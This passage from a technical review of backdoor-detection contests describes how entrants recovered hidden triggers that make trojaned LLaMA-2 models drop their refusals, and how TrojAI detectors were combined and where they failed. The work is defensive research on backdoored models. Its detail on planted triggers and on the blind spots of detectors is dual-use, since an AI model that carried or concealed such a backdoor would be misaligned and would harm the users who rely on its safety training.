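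The comparison works only because all five models came from the same source and started with identical embedding tables, so any distance between their embeddings comes from fine-tuning. Models trained from different random weights would have unrelated embeddings, and the distances between them would not help identify triggers.

A defender with one trojaned model could compare it with the public LLaMA-2, but safety training also moves the embeddings of tokens unrelated to the trigger, such as words common in refusals. The five contest models had nearly the same safety training, so comparing them with each other should cancel much of that movement and leave mainly the effect of their different triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models in practice.

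Krystof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distance over the four other models and considered only tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Because the organisers had said that some triggers were readable English, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

Mitka still had to find the order of the tokens. Six tokens have 720 possible orders, and generating and scoring replies for each would have been slow. Mitka instead computed each model's internal summary of every sequence and looked for the order on which the models differed most, extending the embedding comparison from single tokens to whole strings. Mitka recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark.

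### Search without the embedding comparison

The third team, Cod, searched for strings that made harmful replies likely, using sample replies from an earlier trojaned model, and didn't compare the models. The likelihood of a given reply is faster to compute than a reward and has a gradient with respect to the trigger, so the team could use GCG. Its genetic algorithm kept the five best strings, combined and shuffled their tokens, improved them with GCG, and selected the next five by reward. The GCG step produced the largest improvements.

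TML also used a gradient-based method. Models 1 and 4 refused most harmful requests in nearly the same words, so the team looked for tokens that made this refusal less likely. They used the gradient to narrow the candidates to 1,024 tokens.

Rando and colleagues report these average rewards on the private questions:

| Model | No trigger | Organisers' trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
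| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 | −6.09 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 | −5.05 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 | −4.75 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 | −4.86 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 | 0.30 |
| Total | 12.05 | −37.73 | −33.41 | −29.70 | −20.45 |

TML closed 91% of the gap between no trigger and the organisers' triggers, Mitka 84% and Cod 65%. TML fell furthest short on model 1, where comparing embeddings had left the most candidates. Cod did respectably on four models but failed almost completely on model 5, where the two teams that compared embeddings did well.

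Some strings worked well without being the planted trigger. TML's string for model 3 shared only the fragment "L4bb" with SpyL4bb but scored nearly as well. Its string for model 4 shared no token with ILoveAppleJuice and produced more harmful replies than the real trigger. Rando and colleagues say that this was the only submission to beat a planted trigger, but their results for model 4 include another that did, from the team A_struggling_day, with a reward of −6.02.

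In the organisers' preliminary tests, five random strings lowered model 1's average reward from 2.78 to −0.50, so a low reward is weak evidence that a search has found the planted trigger.

Entrants at SaTML came much closer to the planted triggers than those in the 2023 challenge, although only the 2023 challenge scored them on this. This is probably because each SaTML model had one short, odd trigger that appeared in a quarter of its training data, which noticeably changed a few embeddings. The 2023 challenge's Pythia models had 1,000 triggers made of ordinary words, so no small set of tokens would have stood out.

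### General search and knowledge of the contest

The winning entries combined search methods that could work on other models with information that only an entrant would have:

| Technique | What it needs | Available to a buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with the mellowmax loss | Weights and the exact target text | Weights often, target text rarely |
| Starting from known triggers | Triggers of other trojans in the same model | Almost never |
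| Embedding comparison | Several models with one source and different triggers | Rarely |
| Completing readable words | A hint about the form of the trigger | No |
| Random search guided by a reward model | A measure of the suspected harm | Yes, if the buyer knows what harm to look for |
| Gradient against a standard refusal | A model that refuses in nearly fixed words | Sometimes |
| Genetic search with GCG | Examples of harmful replies | Usually |

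Cod's entry is the best evidence for general search, because it reached about two-thirds of the planted triggers' effect without using the other contest models. But it searched for one known kind of harm, and a buyer wouldn't know whether a trojan turned off refusals, inserted flawed code or did something else.

Not knowing the target text is a smaller problem than it was in 2023, because BAIT can often recover a fixed target from the model alone. A defender could then use GCG to search for a trigger that produces that text. GCG would probably find a string that works, but the 2023 results suggest that it wouldn't be the attacker's trigger. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues is a more promising way to find the original wording, because it takes candidate phrases from training examples that the model has memorised. Like the embedding comparison, this narrows the search to a few likely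 tokens, but it needs only one model.

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) also filter the vocabulary before searching, then check the results in a separate step, which they consider critical. They reword the prompts without changing their meaning, and apply special perturbations, to see whether a string behaves like a planted trigger or an accidental one. They tested the method on TrojAI models and on models with poisoned safety training. The 2023 entrants had no reliable check of this kind.

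### CLAS 2024 and later contests

The models track of CLAS 2024 resembled the 2023 challenge, with known targets and hundreds of trojans in one code-writing model. VIPL reports that its winning team, Matrix666, combined gradient-guided search with jailbreak attacks and membership inference, and that the team's REASR was 12.1% higher than the runner-up's. The leading teams in 2023 all scored close to 100%, so the choice of search method mattered more in 2024.

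Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It addresses the weakness of the 2023 entries, because planted triggers were in the training data and accidental ones almost certainly were not. SRI's memorization score in TrojAI is based on a similar idea. VIPL's announcement doesn't explain how the team combined the three parts, so it isn't clear how much membership inference contributed.

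*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) later used the track to test AI agents, which had to write their own trigger-recovery methods. The best agent closed 39.9% of the gap between the organisers' baseline and the top human entry. An agent based on GPT-4o closed 10.4% on its own and 8.8% when given ideas from published papers and leading entrants' reports. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents could do. They do suggest that implementing the search well was a large part of the winning team's advantage.

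For the agents track, the NeurIPS description of the contest sets out the task but no winning method.

In a more recent contest, the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with hidden triggers. According to an entrant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, these were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which at 671 billion parameters is too large for most people to run at full precision. The entrant first tried prompting the models and studying their activations, which failed, and then solved some of them using methods that need the weights.

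Comparing a trojaned model with a related one also helped in a similar puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a team that looked for input tokens after which the trojaned model's predictions differed most from its base model's, then built candidate triggers from those tokens. The candidates revealed nothing unusual, but comparing the two models' outputs, activations and weights guided the team's later, more successful attempts. The SaTML embedding comparison used the same general idea, but with sibling models instead of a base model. It is unclear whether entrants in the SaTML 2026 anti-backdoor challenge reused any of these methods.

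## Combining several detectors

Weight analysis, response features and trigger inversion use different evidence, so they may fail on different models. Running several detectors on each model and merging their outputs could therefore correct some of their mistakes. Reese and colleagues report three studies of this approach, using detectors entered in TrojAI. The results varied a lot with the merging method, and the best ones came from models also used to tune the merging.

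### The jury theorem

The usual argument for combining detectors comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose jurors vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one juror's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The majority vote of three or more jurors is then right more often than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

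If three detectors each classify 80% of models correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With 11 such detectors, it would be right 98.8% of the time.

Without independence, the result depends on how the errors overlap. In each row below, every detector is wrong about 20 of 100 models:

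| Where the errors fall | Correlation between two detectors' errors | Models the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same model | −0.25 | 100 |
| Independently | 0 | 89.6 on average |
| All three on the same 20 models | 1 | 80 |
| Always exactly two on the same model | 0.375 | 70 |

In the last row, the 60 errors fall on 30 models, two per model, so the majority vote is wrong on all 30. Voting makes the results worse in this case, even though the errors are less correlated than when all three detectors fail together. A moderate correlation therefore does not guarantee that voting will help.

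Reese and colleagues cite a more general version of the theorem, in which voters differ in ability and better voters can get more weight. They expect a large enough set of TrojAI detectors to be almost always right. That seems too optimistic, because many entries were successive versions of one team's detector. In Round 2, for example, the five entries with the lowest test loss all came from the Purdue–Rutgers team.

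### Stacking the TrojAI entries

Stacking replaces the vote with a trained model, the combiner, which learns how much to rely on each detector:

1. Run every detector on a set of labelled models that it was not trained on.
2. Describe each model by the detectors' outputs. With 17 detectors, each model becomes a list of 17 numbers.
3. Train the combiner to predict the label from this list.
4. For a new model, run all the detectors and feed their outputs to the combiner.

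The condition in step 1 is important because a detector that has memorised its training models looks almost perfect on them, and the combiner would learn to give it too much weight.

NIST applied stacking to TrojAI's first nine rounds, using outputs stored from the competition. It treated every submission as a separate detector and kept those with a cross-entropy loss below 0.44 on the test models, leaving 5 to 20 per round. It changed outputs of 0 to 10⁻¹² and outputs of 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹², and replaced missing outputs with 0.5.

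NIST compared two combiners. LASSO is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Its prediction *ŷ* is a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs plus a constant, and it minimises

(1/2*n*) Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where *n* is the number of models, *yᵢ* is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, βⱼ is the weight on detector *j*, and α is 0.005. The penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, so LASSO can drop detectors that add little. The other combiner first compresses the outputs into a smaller set of uncorrelated numbers, then fits a support vector machine (SVM), a more complex kind of regression. It uses every detector.

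These are the losses, with the lowest in each set of models in bold:

| Round | Detectors | Test, best single | Test, LASSO | Test, SVM | Holdout, best single | Holdout, LASSO | Holdout, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.303 | 0.274 | **0.189** | 0.225 | **0.221** | 0.258 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.324 | 0.267 | **0.266** | **0.383** | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.299 | **0.165** | 0.191 | 0.293 | **0.171** | 0.232 |
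| 4 | 10 | 0.322 | 0.212 | **0.156** | 0.318 | **0.247** | 0.259 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.252 | 0.161 | **0.087** | 0.241 | **0.152** | 0.179 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.255 | **0.166** | 0.240 | **0.296** | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.297 | 0.226 | **0.180** | 0.322 | 0.221 | **0.188** |
| 8 | 7 | 0.307 | **0.253** | 0.334 | **0.399** | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.326 | 0.330 | **0.304** | **0.391** | 0.487 | 0.605 |

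An ensemble had the lowest loss on the test models in all nine rounds, but on the holdout models in only five. (The report's discussion also lists Round 6 as an ensemble win, but its table shows otherwise.) LASSO clearly succeeded in Round 3, where its loss barely changed between the two sets and was about 40% below that of the best single detector. But in Round 2, its loss rose from 0.267 on the test models to 0.716 on the holdout models, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time.

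NIST almost certainly computed the ensembles' test figures on the same models it had used to fit the combiners. Reese and colleagues don't state this directly for the stacking study, but they refer to the test data as training data in its conclusions, and the companion study on random forests explicitly used the test models for training. The nine wins out of nine are therefore weak evidence of how stacking would do on new models.

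The holdout comparison is fairer, although it slightly favours the single detectors because the best one is chosen by its holdout score, which nobody could have known in advance. In Round 1, the detector with the lowest test loss scored 0.281 on the holdout models, compared with 0.225 for the best detector there. LASSO beats the first comfortably and the second only narrowly. If a user had picked both the detector and the combiner by test loss, the ensemble would still have won in the same five rounds and lost in the same four.

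### Why stacking failed in four rounds

The loss changed between test and holdout by an average of 13.8% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM. Reese and colleagues conclude that single detectors are currently the more reliable choice. But these averages overstate the problem, because they count decreases in loss as well as increases, and a small change from a low loss is large in percentage terms. LASSO's loss fell in Rounds 1, 5 and 7. The SVM's loss in Round 5 more than doubled, from 0.087 to 0.179, but was still well below the best single detector's 0.241.

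Their main explanation is overfitting, which is consistent with the SVM's larger average change. It is less convincing for LASSO in Round 6, where the loss rose from 0.166 to 0.343 even though LASSO had only seven weights and a constant to fit to 480 models.

A few extreme outputs could also explain this. A linear regression can give values above 1 or below 0, which aren't probabilities and need clipping before a cross-entropy loss can be computed. If NIST clipped them to within 10⁻¹² of 0 or 1, as it did with the detectors' outputs, each confident mistake would have a loss of 27.6. Three such mistakes among 480 models would add 0.17 to the average, nearly all of the rise in Round 6. Round 2's test set had only about 144 models, and two such mistakes in a holdout set of that size would add 0.38. An AUC would show whether LASSO ranked the models badly or was just overconfident about a few,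 but the study reports only the loss.

In Rounds 8 and 9, the detectors themselves did worse on new models. The detector with the lowest test loss did 42% worse on the holdout set in Round 8 and 20% worse in Round 9. A combiner fitted on test outputs can't account for this drop, and it gives most weight to whichever detectors did best on the test models. Some detectors also had no holdout outputs in Rounds 1, 2 and 9, which may have contributed to two of the four failures.

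Reese and colleagues also blame correlation between the detectors. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds and sets of models, and every round had at least one pair above 0.95. But the jury theorem assumes that detectors make independent errors, and accurate detectors have correlated outputs even then, because they are mostly right about the same models. If two yes-or-no detectors are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their outputs have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on equal numbers of clean and trojaned models. At 95% accuracy, the correlation would be 0.81.

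The correlations between detectors also don't predict where stacking worked. On the test models, the correlations averaged 0.81 in the five rounds where the ensembles won on holdout and 0.79 in the four where they lost. Both combiners failed in round 6, which had the least correlated detectors. Even so, the near-duplicate detectors probably added little.

### Random forests

The other two studies used decision trees. A tree sorts models by applying a series of tests to the detectors' outputs. In one of NIST's trees for Round 3, the first test is whether Detector 1 gave 0.1 rather than 0.9, the only two values it gave in that round. If it did, the next test is whether Detector 14's output is at most 0.67. Of the 136 training models that met both conditions, 130 were clean, so the tree assigns a new model that meets them a 4% chance of being trojaned.

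A single deep tree overfits badly. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random resample of the models, with each split chosen from a random subset of the detectors. Forests suit this task because a tree uses only the order of a detector's values, so it can combine TrojAI detectors that gave two or three distinct values with others that gave a different value for every model. A forest's probabilities also stay between 0 and 1 and seldom reach either limit, which avoids the extreme losses that linear regression can produce.

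NIST trained forests of 1,024 trees on the test models of Rounds 3 and 6 and scored them on the holdout models. It also looked for a small set of detectors that would do nearly as well as the full set, since every extra detector adds to the cost of a scan. In Round 3, the selection went as follows:

1. Measure the distance between each pair of detectors as 1 minus Kendall's τ_b, a correlation that compares how they rank the models and allows for ties. Outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 rank four models exactly as 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 do, so the distance between those detectors is zero.
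2. Group similar detectors and keep the one with the lowest loss from each group. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably at about seven groups.
3. Shuffle one detector's outputs at a time. If the forest's accuracy hardly falls, remove that detector. This left four.
4. Add back detectors from any team that the first steps had underrepresented, and repeat the check. This left five.

Step 4 corrected a flaw in the distance measure. Two similar detectors with hundreds of distinct outputs can rank many models differently because of tiny differences in score, so the measure overstates the distance between them. As a result, the first selection included three detectors from the team with the most finely graded outputs, two of which turned out to be unnecessary. In Round 6, the grouping alone produced a good set of four detectors.

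The holdout losses are below. Reese and colleagues identify the teams only by letter, but Team B had the best single detector in both rounds, so it must be Purdue–Rutgers.

| Combination | Round 3, detectors | Round 3, loss | Round 6, detectors | Round 6, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all detectors | 17 | 0.148 | 7 | 0.203 |
| Forest, selected detectors | 5 | 0.149 | 4 | 0.218 |
| Forest, Team A only | 5 | 0.295 | – | – |
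| Forest, Team B only | 9 | 0.233 | 4 | 0.280 |
| Forest, Team C only | 3 | 0.380 | 3 | 0.329 |
| LASSO, all detectors | 17 | 0.171 | 7 | 0.343 |
| Best single detector | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.296 |

Mixed-team forests did better than any single-team forest in both rounds, even with no more detectors. In Round 3, five detectors from three teams had about half the loss of five from Team A and did much better than nine from Team B. In Round 6, four detectors from two teams had a loss of 0.218, compared with 0.280 for four from Team B. So even the leading team's detectors did better when combined with weaker ones from other teams.

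The Round 6 result also changes how to read the stacking study. LASSO and the forest used the same seven detectors, but LASSO did worse than the best single detector and the forest did much better. So the detectors did contain complementary information that LASSO, a linear combiner, didn't use.

NIST repeated the comparison 1,000 times on random subsets of the models. In Round 3, the full forest beat the five selected detectors by only about 0.001 on average. In Round 6, the selected set was slightly worse on average but more dependable. Its highest loss was 0.327, compared with 0.499 for the full set.

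The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory covered more rounds. It took each team's best entry in Rounds 0 to 10, provided its loss was at most 0.65, and combined them with bagged trees, which are similar to a random forest. It fitted the trees on four-fifths of the test models and scored them on the rest, rotating until every model had been scored. The ensemble did better than the best single entry in ten of the eleven rounds:

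| Round | Best single entry | Bagged trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| 6 | 0.256 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 0.256 |

These scores are out-of-sample for the combiner, so they are better evidence than the test figures in the stacking study. They are still somewhat optimistic, because the laboratory chose bagged trees after other combiners, including SVMs, had done no better, and because teams had often adjusted their detectors in response to test scores. Nobody has reported how tree-based combiners did on the holdout models of Rounds 8 and 9, where the single and stacked detectors both got worse.

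All three studies trained their combiners on the labels of the hidden test models (288 models in Round 3) and the outputs of rival teams' detectors, which neither an entrant nor a buyer would have had. The forests show only that combining detectors from different teams helped. Different teams sometimes used similar methods, so the results don't establish that weight analysis and trigger inversion in particular work well together.

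### Combinations in the competition entries

Some entries combined methods within a single detector. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, used both trigger inversion and a trained classifier. The code in SRI's repository, *Trinity TrojAI*, searches separately for polygon patches and colour filters. It then collects features from both searches for a classifier tuned by eight-fold cross-validation.

Combining several detectors was competitive, but it doesn't seem to explain who came first. The Purdue team, whose K-Arm tool needs no trained classifier, had a lower loss than SRI in Rounds 2 to 4, although SRI had the higher AUC in Round 4. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm met the required loss in each of the first four rounds.

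Other entrants, including most winners of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, used different methods for different kinds of model or trigger. In Round 11, according to Reese and colleagues, teams typically detected colour filters with surrogate models (stand-ins for the models under test) and used trigger inversion mainly for polygon patches. The jury theorem doesn't apply to this approach, because it uses only one method on each model, so there are no other votes to correct an error. The benefit comes from choosing the right method for each case, which is much easier when the organisers have supplied labelled examples of each.

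Using several methods wasn't necessary for a top score either, as linear weight classification showed in Round 11. In the NeurIPS track on naming the target label, PurdueRutgers used only trigger inversion and came close to HRI's mixed entry. Mazeika and colleagues report that in that challenge's final round, which used only digit classifiers, a team from Indiana University Bloomington achieved a perfect AUC with one deep classifier on the networks' parameters. Exness, which had won the main detection track with several solutions, scored 0.997. No entrant in these contests published the score of each component on the same hidden models, so we can't tell how much Exness or HRI gained from combining methods.

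The best-measured gain comes from adding Ex-Ray's check for natural triggers to other tools. It improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41%, Neural Cleanse by 25%, and a scanner from SRI by 2 to 15%. The gain for SRI's scanner may have been smaller because it already filtered out some of the same false alarms.

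## How detectors performed on models from other rounds

A good holdout score shows that a detector works on other models made the same way. Its performance on models made differently depends partly on what its developer may change. The developer can freeze the trained detector and run it on another round's models, or keep only the method and refit it by retraining on the new round's labelled models and adjusting features and cut-offs. Buyers rarely have labelled models, so they need a detector that works without refitting, but nearly all of TrojAI's published scores come from refitted detectors.

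### Image detectors rerun on neighbouring rounds

NIST ran the frozen image detectors submitted in Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. The shift between rounds was modest, since every model was an image classifier. However, in Round 4 the organisers supplied fewer clean images and used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), which they had not used in Round 2.

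Reese and colleagues show the cross-entropy losses as heat maps and describe them in words:

| Entry | On Round 2 models | On Round 3 models | On Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 2 | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| SRI, Round 2 | Good | Slight transfer | Slight transfer |
| UCSD, Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI, Round 3 | Slightly better than UCSD | Slightly worse than UCSD | Slightly better than UCSD |
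| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | None good |
| SRI, Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 4 | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

Later rounds are a better test of an entry's transfer than earlier ones, and no team's entries did well on them. This includes the Purdue–Rutgers entries, even though that team's main tools were trigger-inversion methods that need labelled models only for tuning. Reese and colleagues count it as a success that the Purdue–Rutgers entries covered more rounds as the programme went on. But a Round 4 entry that works on Round 2 models is weak evidence of transfer, because its developers already had Round 2's labelled models and could tune on them.

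The reruns may overstate the failure, because cross-entropy also penalises poor calibration. In Round 12, one team's entry that gave only two different outputs had a loss of 0.147 and an AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team had a worse loss (0.244) but a better AUC (0.992). A frozen detector might likewise still rank new models fairly well even if its probabilities are no longer reliable. AUC figures for the reruns would show whether this happened, but the heat maps show only losses.

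NIST also tried to run older detectors on the image classifiers from September 2022. The detectors couldn't load the newer models because PyTorch, the software library they relied on, had changed. A buyer who downloads an old detector could have the same problem.

### Training, test and holdout losses in Round 4

NIST also checked whether the Round 4 entries had overfitted to particular models. It ran them on the round's training, test and holdout models and tracked each team's losses across submissions.

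The first Purdue–Rutgers entry did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, the usual sign of overfitting. The fifth had a higher training loss, but its test and holdout losses fell enough to pass the round. SRI's last entry showed the same pattern of higher training loss and lower test and holdout losses.

Test losses were not much better than holdout losses, so the teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test models through repeated submissions. In Rounds 8 and 9, however, the detectors with the lowest test loss did noticeably worse on holdout models. The Round 4 detectors did well on unseen models from their own round, so their weaker results on other rounds probably come from differences between the rounds.

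Some late entries were much worse than earlier ones from the same team. Reese and colleagues suggest that teams tried riskier ideas once they had passed a round. So a team's last submission may not be its best detector, and averaging all its submissions would understate what the team could do.

### Game-playing agents in new environments

SRI's Jacobian-based detector for game-playing agents transferred much better. When the organisers randomised the environments in August 2023, its AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 without any tuning.

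Linear weight classification lost 0.11 on the same change, even though Huster and colleagues refitted it on August's training models. Reese and colleagues attribute the stability of SRI's detector to its simple assumption that a trojan distorts an agent's estimate of which states are dangerous. This assumption doesn't depend on the trigger or the environment.

However, the shift was limited, because the agents still had to avoid lava in the new surroundings. A trojan that made an agent waste time might not affect its reaction to danger. The phrase "without any tuning" also leaves some doubt about whether SRI retrained the classifier on August's labelled agents with the same settings.

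### Language models

The Purdue team developed BAIT during the first version of the April 2024 language-model round. When the organisers released a revised version, BAIT was the first entry from any team, weeks before the next, and it scored 1.00. The team therefore could not have adjusted BAIT beforehand in response to scores on the revised test models.

The size of this shift is hard to judge because Reese and colleagues mention differences between the versions but don't describe them alongside the result. The score may also be less precise than it looks, because the round was so small. If a detector had a true AUC of 0.95, and its scores for clean and trojaned models followed two normal curves of equal width, it would get a perfect AUC about 40% of the time on six clean and six trojaned models.

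Detectors did much worse in the October 2024 language-model round. On its 136 test models, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy loss above 1.0. Success in April therefore did not give any team a detector that worked on the programme's next set of language models. These scores don't prove that BAIT itself failed, because NIST's summary of them doesn't cover individual methods.

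### An unseen trigger on clothing images

Huster and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in which only the trigger changed. They trained 400 small classifiers from random weights on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Some classifiers were clean, some had a checkerboard trigger that changes few pixels, and some had a watermark trigger that changes many pixels slightly. Both triggers worked essentially every time.

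They trained a weight classifier on half of the clean models and all the models with one trigger, then tested it on the other half and the other trigger:

| Architecture | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
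| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted version transferred well, so at least part of what it learned was common to both trojans. The unsorted version's scores are little evidence about transfer, because the arbitrary order of hidden units made it fail even when the trigger stayed the same.

TrojAI's Round 13 was a harder test because the object detectors in its test set differed from the training models in overall distribution as well as in triggers. Linear weight classification did little better than guessing, with or without sorting, and only Purdue's trigger-inversion tool, ODSCAN, scored above 0.8.

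Trigger inversion has an advantage here because it runs a new search on each model instead of relying on a signature learned from other models. The image reruns show that a new search isn't always enough. An inversion method still needs a cut-off for what counts as a suspicious trigger, and the right cut-off can change from round to round.

### Refitted methods by round

The next table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues published for each kind of method. Bold marks the scores that they attribute to trigger inversion in their results table.

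| Round and models | Weight analysis | Response features | Trigger inversion | Method unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | – | – | **0.91** | – |
| 2, images | – | – | **0.91** | – |
| 3, images | – | – | **0.92** | – |
| 4, images | – | – | **0.93** | – |
| 5, sentiment | – | – | **0.95** | – |
| 6, sentiment | – | – | **0.94** | – |
| 7, named entities | – | – | **0.92** | – |
| 8, question answering | – | – | **0.92** | – |
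| 9, three text tasks | 0.77 | – | **0.92** | – |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | **0.96** | – |
| 11, images | 0.99 | 0.90 | **0.86** | – |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.76 | **0.93** | – |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | **1.00** | – | – |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | **1.00** | – | – |
| 17, Android malware | 0.99 | – | – | **0.99** |
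| 18, network malware | 0.72 | – | – | **0.71** |
| April 2024, language models | – | **1.00** | – | – |

A dash means the published tables give no score, though someone may have tried the method. The response-feature scores for Rounds 12 and 13 come from the report's text.

Reese and colleagues credit trigger inversion with results in 17 rounds, but several of the entries they count don't invert triggers. They write that SRI's detector for game-playing agents performs no explicit trigger inversion, so Rounds 14 and 16 don't belong in that count. The two malware entries are also from SRI, whose chapter on inversion describes no inversion method for malware. In the language-model round, SRI measured memorization and BAIT searched for the target, so neither entry recovered a trigger.

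That leaves 12 rounds, or 13 if BAIT's search for the target counts as a form of inversion. The method's record is still excellent, with a best AUC of at least 0.90 in 11 of the 12 rounds, compared with 15 of 17 before the reclassification. But the range of models is narrower, because all 12 rounds used image classifiers, object detectors or text classifiers.

The reclassification also leaves only four rounds, down from eight, for comparing inversion with weight analysis. In the published results, inversion is ahead in three rounds, weight analysis in two, and they tie in three. After the reclassification, inversion is ahead in Rounds 9 and 13, weight analysis is ahead in Round 11, and they tie in Round 10. Four rounds are too few to say that one method is generally better. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger in the later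 rounds, but several of the later results behind that claim came from other methods.

The count could still be off by a round or two. SRI's lower score in Round 9 may come from TABDet, its classifier of text-model outputs, but Purdue's 0.92 is the best inversion score either way. The Purdue team's Round 15 entry, which was the best of that round with an AUC of 0.99, is missing from the inversion results, and the count would rise by one if that entry used inversion.

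A team's name doesn't reliably indicate its method. Purdue is best known for inversion, but one of its entries in the PDF malware round was a classifier trained on responses, as shown by its settings for computing Jacobians and for gradient boosting. That entry had the highest AUC of the round.

Results from later rounds were mixed. In September and October 2024, the best teams had AUCs of at least 0.98 on two new sets of game-playing agents. On the Windows malware detectors of August 2024, no entry met NIST's usual standard of an AUC of 0.85 and a loss below 0.5, and the five best averaged 0.72. So refitting didn't guarantee success, even on malware detectors, where earlier entries had been nearly perfect.

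### One procedure across six rounds

The table shows the best scores teams achieved with each kind of method. These scores may come from different teams, and teams changed their features, classifiers and searches between rounds, so the table doesn't show how well any single procedure carried over from one round to another.

Huster and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence on a single procedure. They refitted linear weight classification in the same way for each round and compared it with the best rival entry, which was usually tailored to that round:

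| Round | Linear weight classification | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 11, images | 0.99 | 0.96 | +0.03 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.11 |

In four of the six rounds, rivals gained at most 0.02 by tailoring their methods. A team with enough labelled models of the right kind could therefore save a lot of work by starting with this procedure. In Round 13, the labelled models were of the wrong kind, and the procedure could not make up for that.

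### Harder trojans at NeurIPS 2022

The final round of the 2022 detection track used harder trojans. In that round, Exness fell from first to third, and QCRI and HRI dropped out of the top three. Mazeika and colleagues list two perfect scores, one for Di Tang and one for the Indiana University Bloomington team. Di Tang had also won the evasive track.

Exness's approach held up well, scoring 0.997, although it ordered about 750 pairs of networks wrongly, up from about 50. The Neural Cleanse baseline fell from 0.737 to 0.603, and the MNTD baseline fell from 0.634 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Part of each change may be due to the models, since the final round used only digit classifiers and the main round used four kinds of network.

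### Which models were hard to classify

NIST studied which models detectors get wrong, which average scores don't show, using the better entries from each of 15 rounds. For each detector, it trained a decision tree that used how the organisers had built and trained a model to predict whether the detector would be right about it. NIST then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each trait mattered. It counted a detector as insensitive to a trait if the effect was 2 percentage points or less.

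Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors are often insensitive to a model's architecture and to the source of its training data. In Round 4, for example, architecture shifted accuracy by about 0.5 points and the background images by 0.9. Trigger traits and training settings mattered much more. Some of the larger differences were:

| Round and models | Trait | Correct with trait | Correct without |
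|---|---|---|---|
| 7, named entities | Local trigger | 74% | 88% |
| 8, question answering | Phrase as trigger | 77% | 89% |
| 9, three text tasks | Phrase as trigger in a named-entity model | 32% | 86% |
| 10, object detection | Trigger that causes misclassification | 67% | 89% |
| 10, object detection | Four or more training epochs | 75% | 94% |
| 10, object detection | Colour and lighting distortion in training | 79% | 95% |
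| 11, images | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| 15, question answering | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |

In Round 11, accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20 points lower when the models had no colour-filter trigger. By then, teams had special methods for detecting filters.

For the trigger traits, the "without" group includes clean models, which can hide the size of an effect. In Round 10, the counts imply that detectors caught 67% of models with a misclassification trigger but about 93% of the other trojaned models. A single AUC for the round averages over these different cases.

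The finding about architecture is based on averages across teams, which can hide problems in individual detectors. In Round 11, for example, Perspecta–IUB's entries were right on 95% of ResNet models but only 67% of MobileNet models. Round 15 is also a clear exception, as the last row shows. More importantly, teams generally had labelled training models of the same architectures as the test models. The study therefore shows that detectors could work on several architectures included in the training models, but not that they would work on a new one.

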